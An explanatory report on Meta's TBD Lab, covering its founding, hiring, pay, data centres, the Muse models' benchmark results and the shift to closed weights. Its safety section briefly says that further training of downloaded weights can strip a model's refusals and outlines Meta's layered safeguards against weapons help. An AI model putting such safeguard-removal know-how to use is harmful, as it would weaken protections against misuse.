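# Meta's TBD Lab: how it was formed, what it builds and how it handles safety

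## Why Meta created TBD Lab and where it sits in the company

TBD Lab is the team that develops Meta's largest language models. These programs learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of text and, increasingly, images and video, and in doing so become able to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The lab is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created on 30 June 2025 to hold all of the company's AI teams. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, leads both the lab and the division. The lab's name began as a placeholder, short for "to be determined".

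Meta set up the lab to build a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best in existence at the time. Rivals keep releasing better models, so a company has to keep improving its own to stay at the frontier. Meta had also become known for releasing models with open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and publishing them lets anyone download, run and alter the model. Meta published the weights of Llama, its family of language models from 2023 to 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models on their own servers.

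Superintelligence, the loosest of these terms, usually means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field, though Goldman (2025) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that it has no agreed formal definition. Zuckerberg's version is "personal superintelligence", an AI that serves each person's goals, partly through smart glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears.

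### Llama 4 and its benchmark scores

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a newsletter article on the launch, reported that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on seven tests of vision, coding, knowledge and reasoning. But Meta had no reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one, and Fortune (2025) listed Meta's lack of one among the reasons it was falling behind.

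The launch then led to an argument about Maverick's score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. LMArena rates each model from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, enough for second place. Developers who downloaded Maverick found that it behaved differently from the experimental version. Ethan Mollick, an academic who compared the two, wrote that the answers "aren't close", in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*.

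LMArena agreed with the critics on the main point, writing that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. In the same statement, preserved by Willison (2025), it released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests for inspection. It then rated the ordinary Maverick, which ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of them months old by then, according to TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*; one user found it in 32nd place.

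Meta had a partial defence for using a customised version. The leaderboard's rules did not forbid it, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then the head of generative AI at Meta, also denied a more serious, unconfirmed rumour that the company had trained the models on the test questions.

A wider study of the leaderboard made the episode look less unusual. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena contests and found that LMArena let a few favoured companies test many variants privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 in a single month before Llama 4 came out, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon had used private testing too. If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating carried ordinary random error, the highest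 rating would still be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. A company that published only that rating would seem to have made progress when it had made none. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a rival developer with its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper disclosed.

### What became of Behemoth

Behemoth was meant to be the family's most important model. It had about 2 trillion parameters, according to Analytics India Magazine, and part of its purpose was to help train smaller models, which can learn from a large model's outputs at far lower cost than from raw data alone. Even in Meta's preview, an early version trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models, though it beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several tests.

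Meta first planned internally to release Behemoth in April 2025, alongside a developer conference, and then in June. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed it again, to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model and, according to RTÉ's summary of the report, staff doubted that the improvements justified a release. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4, according to the passage quoted in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Meta had never publicly committed to a date and did not comment.

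By July, sources had told the New York Times that Meta had finished training Behemoth, found the internal results underwhelming, and stopped testing it when the new division opened. They also said some of the division's leaders were discussing a closed model instead. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* reported the company's response that its position on open models was "unchanged" and that it had never released everything it developed. Meta did not release Behemoth. When Fortune (2026) covered the launch of Muse Spark, the new division's first model, on 8 April 2026, it listed Llama 4, from a year earlier, as Meta's previous model.

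### The call to Wang and the Scale AI deal

Zuckerberg had begun looking for help within weeks of the Llama 4 launch. In April 2025 he messaged Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, on WhatsApp to ask whether he had time for a call. They spoke for about 44 minutes, by Zuckerberg's recollection, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts the memo's first two principles. The first was "talent density", meaning that a lab needs few people if they are very good, and the second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was unhappy with the path Llama 4 had put Meta on and was ready to rebuild the team.

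The two men gave this account on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, in an episode published in October 2026 on the day Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model to that point. They had good reason to present the events as the start of a success, but the timing agrees with what Fortune's reporters found in June 2025, and the two principles match what Meta then did.

Meta first tried to buy into other AI companies. Zuckerberg approached Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the search company Perplexity, but neither deal went through. According to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, which valued the company at roughly $29 billion, and Wang moved to Meta as part of the deal. The shares carried no voting rights. Scale AI supplies labelled data by organising people to write,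 sort and grade the examples that other companies' models learn from.

Wang was an unusual choice. Goldman observed that he is not a computer scientist and that Meta's many AI researchers might not welcome him. But Zuckerberg later said he wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs, and Wang was well placed to do that because the company he founded had sold data to nearly all of the leading developers.

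Analysts gave different reasons why Meta, a social media company, needed a frontier model. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) argues that superintelligence was a way for Meta to keep making products that hold people's attention and sell advertising. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told Goldman that Meta wanted the best and most powerful models, "period". Zuckerberg's own explanation is compatible with both. In the podcast episode *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he said that superintelligence would help Meta run the company better. He also said that Meta's products need a particular mix of skills, such as understanding images and video, which Meta can train for if it builds the model itself.

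### From a nameless lab to one of four groups

Zuckerberg announced the new division, MSL, to staff on 30 June 2025, in a memo that Fortune published in full. MSL would include "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and "a new lab focused on developing the next generation of our models". FAIR is the research group Meta founded in 2013 as Facebook AI Research. The new lab did not yet have a name. Zuckerberg listed eleven researchers hired from rivals and said he was still assembling the founding group, partly from within Meta.

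Under the memo's plan, existing teams would keep improving Llama, with versions 4.1 and 4.2 to come, because Llama powered the Meta AI assistant, which had more than one billion monthly users. Meanwhile, the small new group would start on the next generation of models and aim "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". The plan left two groups in one division working on language models.

The name TBD Lab reached the press in August. On the 7th, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources and an internal memo, reported that the lab would lead work on the next Llama and help other MSL teams with model releases and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s New TBD Lab to Lead Development of Next Llama*. The Hans India's *Meta’s Secret “TBD Lab” Gears Up for Llama 4.5*, drawing on the same report, identified the next Llama as Llama 4.5. Meta released no model of that name before Muse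 Spark. In September, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the placeholder had "stuck" because much of what the team would build was still undetermined. According to Jaspreet Singh of Reuters, she said the lab had a few dozen people and one to two years to push Meta's models to the frontier.

The two-track arrangement lasted about seven weeks. Huang, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, had the plan from people familiar with it, and on 19 August Wang confirmed it in a memo to staff. MSL would have four groups:

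- **TBD Lab**, under Wang, trains and scales the large models. Its work covers pre-training (learning from raw data), post-training (further training that shapes how a model behaves) and reasoning, and Wang also wanted it to explore an "omni" model. It took over Llama as well.
- **FAIR** does longer-term research. Rob Fergus ran it day to day, with Yann LeCun, its founder, heading fundamental research, according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*.
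- **Products and Applied Research**, under Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, turns models into features such as the Meta AI assistant. Capital Brief named Daniel Gross, previously of Safe Superintelligence, as his fellow leader.
- **MSL Infra**, under Aparna Ramani, builds and maintains the computing systems on which the others depend.

TBD Lab gets research ideas from FAIR and computing capacity from the infrastructure group, and it supplies trained models to the product group. Shengjia Zhao, one of the eleven recruits, became chief scientist.

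The people who had run Llama lost the most in the reorganisation. Wang dissolved the AGI Foundations team, which had been responsible for Llama, and moved its staff elsewhere. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* cited a person familiar with the matter who said there were no layoffs. Al-Dahle did not get a group to lead. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, lost his oversight of generative AI because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg, although Meta told the press that Cox "remains heavily involved" in its other AI work. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* reported both changes, along with a pause in hiring across MSL for all but critical roles. The reorganisation fit the second principle of Wang's April memo, which was to start from scratch.

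### FAIR, LeCun and the October cuts

The August memo changed FAIR's purpose. For more than a decade, the group had chosen its own problems and published the results, including PyTorch, the free software that much of the industry uses to train its models. Its leader, Joelle Pineau, had left in May 2025. Wang now called FAIR "an innovation engine for MSL" and wanted its ideas to go into TBD Lab's large training runs. This gives researchers a quicker way to get their work into products, but it also means that research topics are judged by how well they serve one kind of model.

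Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, had argued for years that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, let alone beyond it. In his view, a system that learns mainly by predicting text picks up patterns in what people write without a dependable grasp of the physical world. To plan, it would need a "world model", an internal model that predicts the consequences of the system's actions, and he wanted to train such models largely on video. Some of the researchers Zuckerberg tried to recruit in 2025 had already noticed that LeCun disagreed with the strategy they would be working on.

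In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in MSL. The cuts hit FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure group, while TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring. Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each person would carry more of the load. This was the talent-density argument again, and the lab was spared because it was already the small, newly recruited group that Wang wanted the rest of the division to resemble. The older teams had heard in August that the reorganisation involved no layoffs, but the cuts showed them that TBD Lab took priority.

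The following month, LeCun announced that he was leaving to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs and work on world models. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he described Wang as young and a fast learner, but inexperienced, with no background in how research works or in what attracts researchers and drives them away. He called language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He also said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and that Zuckerberg had then lost confidence in everyone involved.

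LeCun's complaint about Wang is easier to discount because he had lost influence to Wang and by then had a competing company to promote. His remarks on Llama 4 are harder to discount, since they fit what LMArena had found in April 2025 and what Zuckerberg later said about rebuilding the team. Meta still went ahead with language models, though it did not train them on text alone. Zuckerberg said on the podcast that the company had trained the Muse models on a great deal of visual data, and that Wang had insisted on this from the beginning. He did not present this as an answer to LeCun, and it addresses only part of LeCun's objection, which is to the method of prediction as well as the data.

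Wang still led MSL in late 2026, and the division had released several Muse models by then. The name TBD Lab had become much harder to find. Fortune credited Muse Spark to MSL as a whole, and Witman did the same with Muse Wonder, so outsiders can rarely tell which of the division's groups did what.

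## Leaders, researchers, pay and computing power

Since the summer of 2025, Meta has spent heavily on researchers who can design a frontier model for TBD Lab and on the computing power to train it. The data centres cost far more than the pay packages, though the pay packages drew most of the attention.

### Wang, Zhao and the senior researchers

Wang founded Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old MIT student, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*, and had never led a research group that built large models before joining Meta. On 25 July 2025 Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of MSL. At OpenAI, Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had led the work on synthetic data, training examples generated by models instead of written by people. Zuckerberg said Zhao had co-founded the new lab and been its lead scientist from the first day.

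*Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* gives a less flattering account, citing people familiar with the matter. They said that Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI within days of joining Meta and signed the paperwork to do so, and that Meta gave him the title soon afterwards. Both accounts may be true, in which case Meta used the title at least partly to keep him.

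The other founding researchers had worked on most stages of building a model. Seven of the eleven people Zuckerberg named in his June memo came from OpenAI. Trapit Bansal had worked there on reasoning models, Hongyu Ren had led a post-training group, and Jiahui Yu had led the team working on perception, which is how a model processes images and other sensory data. Jack Rae had been a technical lead for the pre-training of Google's Gemini. Joel Pobar came from Anthropic, where he worked on inference, which means running a finished model for users. Meta had no reasoning model when it released Llama 4, and several of these people had built one elsewhere.

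In June 2026 Meta appointed Dawn Song as vice-president of AI research. According to Hale's *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (2026), Song wants AI to add to what people can do and considers many benchmarks irrelevant.

### A small lab by design

The case for "talent density", Wang's preference for a few very good people, rests on how researchers train large models. A lab can do only a few full-scale training runs, and everyone's work has to fit into them. A poor choice of data or design can spoil a run that takes months, and each extra person makes coordination harder. Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg said there are very few 'seats on the boat'* quotes a September 2025 podcast interview in which Zuckerberg called the work "a group science project" that needs 50 to 100 people. He also said the lab had no deadlines imposed from above.

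The lab was smaller than that at first. In September 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, put it at a few dozen people. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, a reporter's account of a visit around that time, describes a couple of dozen researchers at desks beside Zuckerberg's, in an area that required a special badge. Wang, Friedman and Gross were there too. MSL as a whole was far larger. Fortune (2025) wrote in August that Wang oversaw thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers.

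By October 2025 Zuckerberg was telling analysts that Meta had built "the lab with the highest talent density in the industry", according to PPC Land. Outsiders cannot check this because there is no agreed way to measure talent density. Hiring so many senior people in one summer may also carry a risk. A 2011 study of Wall Street research teams in *Organization Science*, cited by Fortune (2025) in September, found that beyond a certain point more high performers made a team's results slightly worse. The finding may not apply to the lab, because financial analysts compete for individual rankings in a way that people training one model together may not.

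### How Zuckerberg recruited

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. In the spring and summer of 2025 he wrote to researchers by email and WhatsApp and invited some of them to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. A researcher at another lab could therefore negotiate directly with the person who controlled the budget. Besides money, Zuckerberg could offer a place in a small team and a large share of Meta's computing power.

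Most of the pay came as restricted stock. The company promises an employee a number of shares and hands them over in instalments, usually over four years, for as long as the employee stays. If a four-year grant has equal instalments, someone who leaves after one year keeps a quarter of the shares. The grant's value rises and falls with the share price, and some packages also include performance bonuses. An employee whose package is reported as "up to" a certain amount therefore receives the full amount only by staying for the full term and meeting every condition.

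Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making his rival look desperate. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, denied that the three had received such bonuses. Both statements can be true, because Altman was talking about offers to OpenAI staff and Beyer only about what the three researchers accepted.

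Matt Deitke is the clearest case of an accepted offer. He was 24, had left a doctorate at the University of Washington, and had co-founded Vercept, a start-up building AI agents. He turned down a first offer of about $125 million. After he met Zuckerberg, Meta doubled it to about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times, and he joined MSL. The larger offer probably influenced his decision, but the meeting may have too.

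The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Zuckerberg had tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, and had approached more than a dozen of its employees when she refused. It put the package offered to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years if he earned top bonuses and Meta's share price grew exceptionally. Meta's spokesman called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch rejected the offer but joined Meta in October 2025 on terms that neither side disclosed.

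Meta has confirmed the general pattern without giving individual pay figures. In October 2025 the company warned that infrastructure would be the largest cause of rising costs in 2026 and pay, "particularly AI talent", the second largest. The Republic quoted the statement in *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

### Who stayed and who left

The first departures came within weeks. In August 2025 Ethan Knight left MSL shortly after joining, and Avi Verma, previously of OpenAI, completed the joining formalities but never showed up for his first day. Rishabh Agarwal, who had started at Meta in April, also resigned, saying he wanted to take a different kind of risk. Several long-serving employees left in the same period, including some who had worked on the older generative AI teams. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with TBD Lab.

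More prominent people left in 2026. Yu, one of the eleven founding recruits, left in August. In September, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person briefed on the matter as saying that Tulloch was leaving TBD Lab after about eleven months. He had delayed leaving until Meta launched the Muse agent. Albergotti could not establish why he was leaving or what he would do next. If his package resembled the six-year one the Journal described, he gave up most of it.

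Meta was still hiring at the same level. Luke Metz joined MSL in late August and reports to Wang. He is another co-founder of Thinking Machines, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). He left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026, and moved to Meta a few months later, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). Given how often researchers like Metz change employers, the loss of a senior researcher after a year is not strong evidence of trouble at Meta in particular.

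Pay helped Meta hire eleven senior researchers from competitors in a few weeks. It is much harder to say whether pay kept them, because reporters write about famous researchers who resign but seldom about those who stay, and the departure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many stayed. Unvested shares give people a reason to stay, but they matter less to someone who is already rich or can get a similar offer elsewhere. Tulloch delayed leaving until the launch, which suggests that finishing the product mattered to him, though the report does not rule out a financial reason for the date.

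### Prometheus

Meta trained the Muse models on Prometheus, a cluster of data centre buildings in New Albany, Ohio. The cluster is on the scale of one gigawatt, roughly the electricity use of several hundred thousand homes. *Inside Prometheus*, Meta's own engineering account (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026), says the site was handling ordinary web traffic two years earlier. The first phase, now complete, links hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in training, across several buildings. Some of the buildings are temporary structures that Meta could put up quickly. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about one million GPUs.

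A large training run divides one calculation among many thousands of chips, which must exchange results and stay synchronized, so one faulty machine can slow or stop the whole job. Engineers therefore track "goodput", the share of a run spent on useful training rather than on waiting, restarting and repeating lost work. For Muse Wonder, Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. A pre-training run on 100,000 GPUs with 85% goodput would waste the equivalent of 15,000 of them.

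Meta also reports one interruption for about every 47,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip working for one hour). On the same hypothetical run of 100,000 GPUs, that would be an interruption about every 28 minutes. Meta has since raised the figure to more than 54,000 hours, or about 32 minutes on that run. The company took these measurements itself and chose which to publish, but they give an idea of how much of the work is keeping the machines running. That work falls largely to the infrastructure teams, which lost staff in the October 2025 cuts.

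### Hyperion

Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is much larger and much less advanced. Meta broke ground in December 2024, when it expected the project to cost more than $10 billion. In 2025 the projected cost was $27 billion for a 2-gigawatt design. In July 2026 Meta raised its plans to 5 gigawatts and more than $50 billion, as Quartz (2026) reported. That excludes processors and related equipment, which bring the total to about $250 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026).

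To power Hyperion, the utility Entergy plans ten new power plants, 1.5 gigawatts of solar generation and storage, and more than 100 miles of transmission lines. No part of Hyperion was operating in April 2026, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*, and Meta was aiming for a first 1.5 gigawatts by late 2027 and the full 5 gigawatts by 2030. Meta therefore did not use Hyperion to train the first Muse models, and on that schedule it will not use it to train any before late 2027.

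In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture to share the cost of the original Hyperion project with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%. According to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025), each side pays its share of about $27 billion for the buildings and the long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment. That works out at roughly $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash at the start, and Meta, which had contributed land and half-finished buildings, took out about $3 billion, according to TelecomTV's *Meta Announces Joint Venture with Funds Managed by Blue Owl Capital*.

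Meta rents the buildings back. The first leases run for four years, with options to extend, so the company could leave if it needed less computing power. Investors would be left with specialised buildings and no tenant. To cover that risk, Meta guaranteed the campus's value for 16 years, according to Particle.news' *Meta and Blue Owl Create $27 Billion JV*. Under such a guarantee, a tenant who leaves has to make up some of the loss if the property has fallen below an agreed value. Meta has spread out the cost of Hyperion and brought in other people's money, but it still carries part of the risk that demand for AI disappoints. Deutscher found it unclear whether Blue Owl would also help to pay for the expansion to 5 gigawatts.

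### What the computing costs, and how pay compares

Meta's capital spending, which goes mostly on data centres and their equipment, was $72.2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the low end of its forecast for the year was $115 billion, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, notes that Meta raised the low end at every quarterly report after that. By October the range was $135 billion to $145 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. The midpoint is almost double the 2025 figure.

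Zuckerberg committed to this before he knew whether the new team could deliver. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he recalled discussions in late 2025, when he was about to commit "like $100 billion, $200 billion" and had not yet seen the models. According to Wang's account in Witman, Li took him aside several times at a gathering of executives in Hawaii to tell him that "this model has to work" and that failure would be very bad for the company's finances.

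Even the largest pay offer looks small next to these sums. If Meta had paid Tulloch the full $1.5 billion over six years, he would have cost $250 million a year, or about 0.35% of capital spending in 2025. A researcher who helped Meta get 0.35% more out of its equipment would have earned that back. Fifty people on Deitke's reported package would cost about $3.1 billion a year, or 4.3% of the 2025 total. This comparison makes the offers look somewhat better value than they are, because Meta's data centres also run its advertising and apps, and a researcher in TBD Lab can improve only the part that serves the lab's models. It also assumes that someone cheaper would not have achieved as much, which is very hard to measure in a team of dozens. But it explains why Zuckerberg could treat nine-figure pay as a minor cost within a much larger, uncertain investment.

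By late 2026, the strain on Meta's finances came from spending on equipment, which reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Gerut reported that Meta would move money out of Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, and create a new class of shares to keep funding AI. Investors still pushed the share price up by more than 5% that evening, encouraged by growing revenue and the early popularity of the new AI products.

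## The Muse models and the move away from open weights

Muse Spark, the rebuilt team's first model, came out on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg created MSL. TBD Lab trains the Muse models, but Meta releases them under MSL's name. The main releases of 2026 are listed below. Meta has also released Muse Image and Muse Video, which generate media.

| Model | Date | Form of release |
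|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed; in the Meta AI app, with a private preview for selected developers |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed; developers pay for access |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Early August | Closed at first |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open weights, Apache licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Closed; strongest setting for partners only |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed; developers pay for access |
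| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed; only for subscribers to Meta's coding tool |
| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | 15 October | Open weights, with limits on commercial use |
| Muse Ember | 9 November | Closed; developers pay for access |

### How Meta trained Muse Spark

Unlike Llama 4, Muse Spark is a reasoning model. It accepts images and text and can use software tools. More than 1,000 physicians helped Meta prepare its health training data. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains the training in some detail and acknowledges weaknesses in coding and in long tasks that an agent carries out alone.

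Over nine months, the team rebuilt pre-training, changing the model's architecture, the method of adjusting its weights and the selection of data. To measure the gain, it trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law to their results, a curve that relates performance to the amount of computation used in training. From this curve, Meta estimates that the new process needs less than a tenth of the computation Llama 4 Maverick needed to reach the same performance.

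Scaling laws often take the form L = A·C^(−α), where L is the model's prediction error, C is the computation, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, for example, a recipe that needs a tenth as much computation as another to reach the same error has an error only about 11% lower when both use the same amount, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. So a modest improvement in error can save a lot of hardware. But Maverick was an easy model to beat, because it was a year old and had disappointed. Meta also says Muse Spark is more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". That probably leaves out its closest rivals, whose developers don't publish how much computation they use.

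During Muse Spark's reinforcement learning, Meta tracked pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves in one attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in sixteen attempts. Training can raise pass@1 while pass@16 stalls if the model settles on one approach and stops trying others. Losing that variety matters because a model that solves a task one time in ten has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen independent attempts (1 − 0.9^16). Both measures rose with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling brought roughly the same gain. Accuracy also rose on tasks that Meta had kept out of training.

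The same stage taught the model to reason briefly, because Meta rewarded correct answers but penalised thinking time. On some tests, including the mathematics competition AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer. It then compressed its reasoning into far fewer tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), before lengthening it again and improving further. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found that Muse Spark used 58 million tokens to complete the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used about as many, while GPT-5.4 used 120 million and Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million.

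Long reasoning also keeps users waiting. Contemplating mode shortens the wait by having several agents work on one problem at the same time. Four agents that each think for a minute use four minutes of computation, but the user waits for little more than one. Meta reports that Muse Spark scored 58% in this mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% without the mode. The two tests may have used different set-ups, so the extra agents may not explain the whole difference.

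### Independent scores, from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

At launch, Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and ranked fourth. By July its score was 43. Artificial Analysis has revised the index several times since the launch, so scores from different months can't be compared directly.

Meta meant version 1.1 of Muse Spark for agents that use tools and operate a computer, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta claimed the model surpassed earlier ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But it still trailed those companies' best models. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave it a score of 51, level with GPT-5.4 and well behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59).

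Version 1.2 rose to fifth place on a test of professional work. Artificial Analysis found that its hallucination rate on a test of knowledge fell from 38% to 28%, while its accuracy slipped from 41% to 38%. It gave fewer false answers mainly because it declined to answer more often. In September, Artificial Analysis gave version 1.3 a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. The setting reserved for partners scored 62, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

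Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, and Witman described it as the first of the lab's models that Meta calls frontier-class. It comes in two versions. Developers can build on plain Wonder through the Meta Model API, which lets their software send requests to Meta's servers. Meta offers the stronger version, Wonder Full, only to subscribers of its coding tool, Muse Code, and not through the API.

Meta emphasised the ability to carry relevant details from one conversation to the next and to continue with a difficult task when the first approach fails. Both versions accept text, images, video and audio and reply in text. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists weaknesses that Meta acknowledges, including weak spatial understanding and errors in reasoning over many steps.

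Meta also tried to show that it had not simply trained Wonder to do well on tests, a natural suspicion after Llama 4. It compared Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and tasks it had not. At the same score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better than Muse Spark 1.3 on the others. Meta attributes this to Wonder Full's larger base model. The result is encouraging, but Meta chose the tasks, and comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of their other differences.

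Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index at launch, according to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Two weeks later the index changed again, and 60% of it now uses private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for. On the new version, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, and Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day.

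The latest score for plain Wonder is much lower. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put it at 44 on 9 November. The article uses tests introduced in the October revision, so the scores should be comparable. By those scores, the best model that Meta sells through its API is at least 14 points behind the leader. Chen's figure for Wonder Full comes from the older index, so that model's current rank is unclear.

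Meta looks stronger on price. Ember, its smallest model, matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for repetitive agent tasks, such as extracting information from long documents.

### From open Llama to closed Muse

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. He argued that developers could adapt them and keep control of their own data, that outside scrutiny would make the models safer, and that wide access would stop a few companies from holding too much power. He wrote that Meta would benefit too, because it would not have to depend on a rival's technology, and that it could afford to give models away because selling access to them was not its business.

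A year later he was more cautious, writing in a letter of 30 July 2025 about personal superintelligence that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". (Meta's executives usually say "open source" when they mean open weights.) The press had already reported that the new division had discussed a closed model.

Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model a little over eight months after the letter. Wang cited safety, saying that after Meta's checks the model was "not suitable for open sourcing". On launch day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models", as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. The newsletter article *Life After Llama* described the move away from open weights as a significant loss for the many developers who had built projects on Llama.

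### The safety case and the commercial case

Wang's reason reflects a real difference in how much control Meta keeps after a release. While a model runs on Meta's servers, the company can watch for misuse, block accounts, add filters or replace the model. It can't recall downloaded weights or see what people do with them. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, and a small amount of training can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

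Meta's April post credits three measures for Muse Spark's refusals to help with biological and chemical weapons. Some would be easier to remove than others if people could download the model. Meta filtered the pre-training data, so the model learned less about these subjects. This is the hardest measure to undo, since someone would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. Meta also trained the model to refuse, which further training can reverse. Finally, Meta put guardrails in the system around the model, which a user running the weights alone wouldn't have. Meta found that Muse Spark was within safe margins "given its deployment context", with all three measures in place.

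Closed weights also suit Meta's business. In July 2026 Meta began charging developers for access to its models, so the 2024 argument that it did not sell access no longer held. If Meta had published the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, hosting companies could have sold access to the same model without paying to train it.

Meta also gets training data by running the models itself. It sells Muse Spark 1.2 at two prices, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. Developers pay $0.10 per million input tokens if they let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers, and $1.25 if they don't. Meta gets no comparable data from people who run a model on their own machines.

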